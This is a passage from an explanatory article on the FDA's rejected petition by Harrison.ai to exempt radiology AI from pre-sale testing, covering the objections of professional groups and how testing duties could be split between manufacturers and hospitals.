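Harrison.ai proposed that manufacturers do less before sale and more afterwards. That would have lowered the cost of launching a product, and the company offered to pay for part of the monitoring. But doctors and hospitals would have had to discover some of the faults that the FDA's reviewers now look for.

The American College of Radiology objected to that shift because American providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. The college proposed conditions rather than asking the FDA to reject the petition outright. Manufacturers would have to make their products compatible with an independent national registry and could sell exempt products only to hospitals that agreed to contribute data.

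One of the college's suggestions could make things worse for atypical patients. The college argues that the FDA could accept tests of the software alone, instead of studies of doctors using it, if only doctors qualified to interpret scans may use the device. But qualified readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues missed many more cancers when the software left them unmarked, and a test of the software alone could not have measured that effect.

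RSNA opposed the exemption because it would move risk from developers to patients and clinicians. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, also criticized the proposal. It wanted proof from several hospital systems before any exemption, and evidence that tools influencing important decisions benefit patients. The FDA refused the exemption, so manufacturers remain responsible for producing test data before sale, though hospitals still pay for most of their own checking afterwards.

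It makes sense to divide testing between manufacturers and hospitals according to what varies from one hospital to another. A horseshoe kidney has much the same shape everywhere, so the manufacturer can test the software for it once, on a shared collection of rare cases, and publish the result. If every hospital had to assemble its own collection, they would duplicate the work, and small hospitals would probably not do it. Scanners, thresholds and record systems differ, and only the hospital can test the software with its own. Insurers or public health systems could pay for this local testing as part of the cost of using AI, as they already do for other quality checks on imaging equipment.
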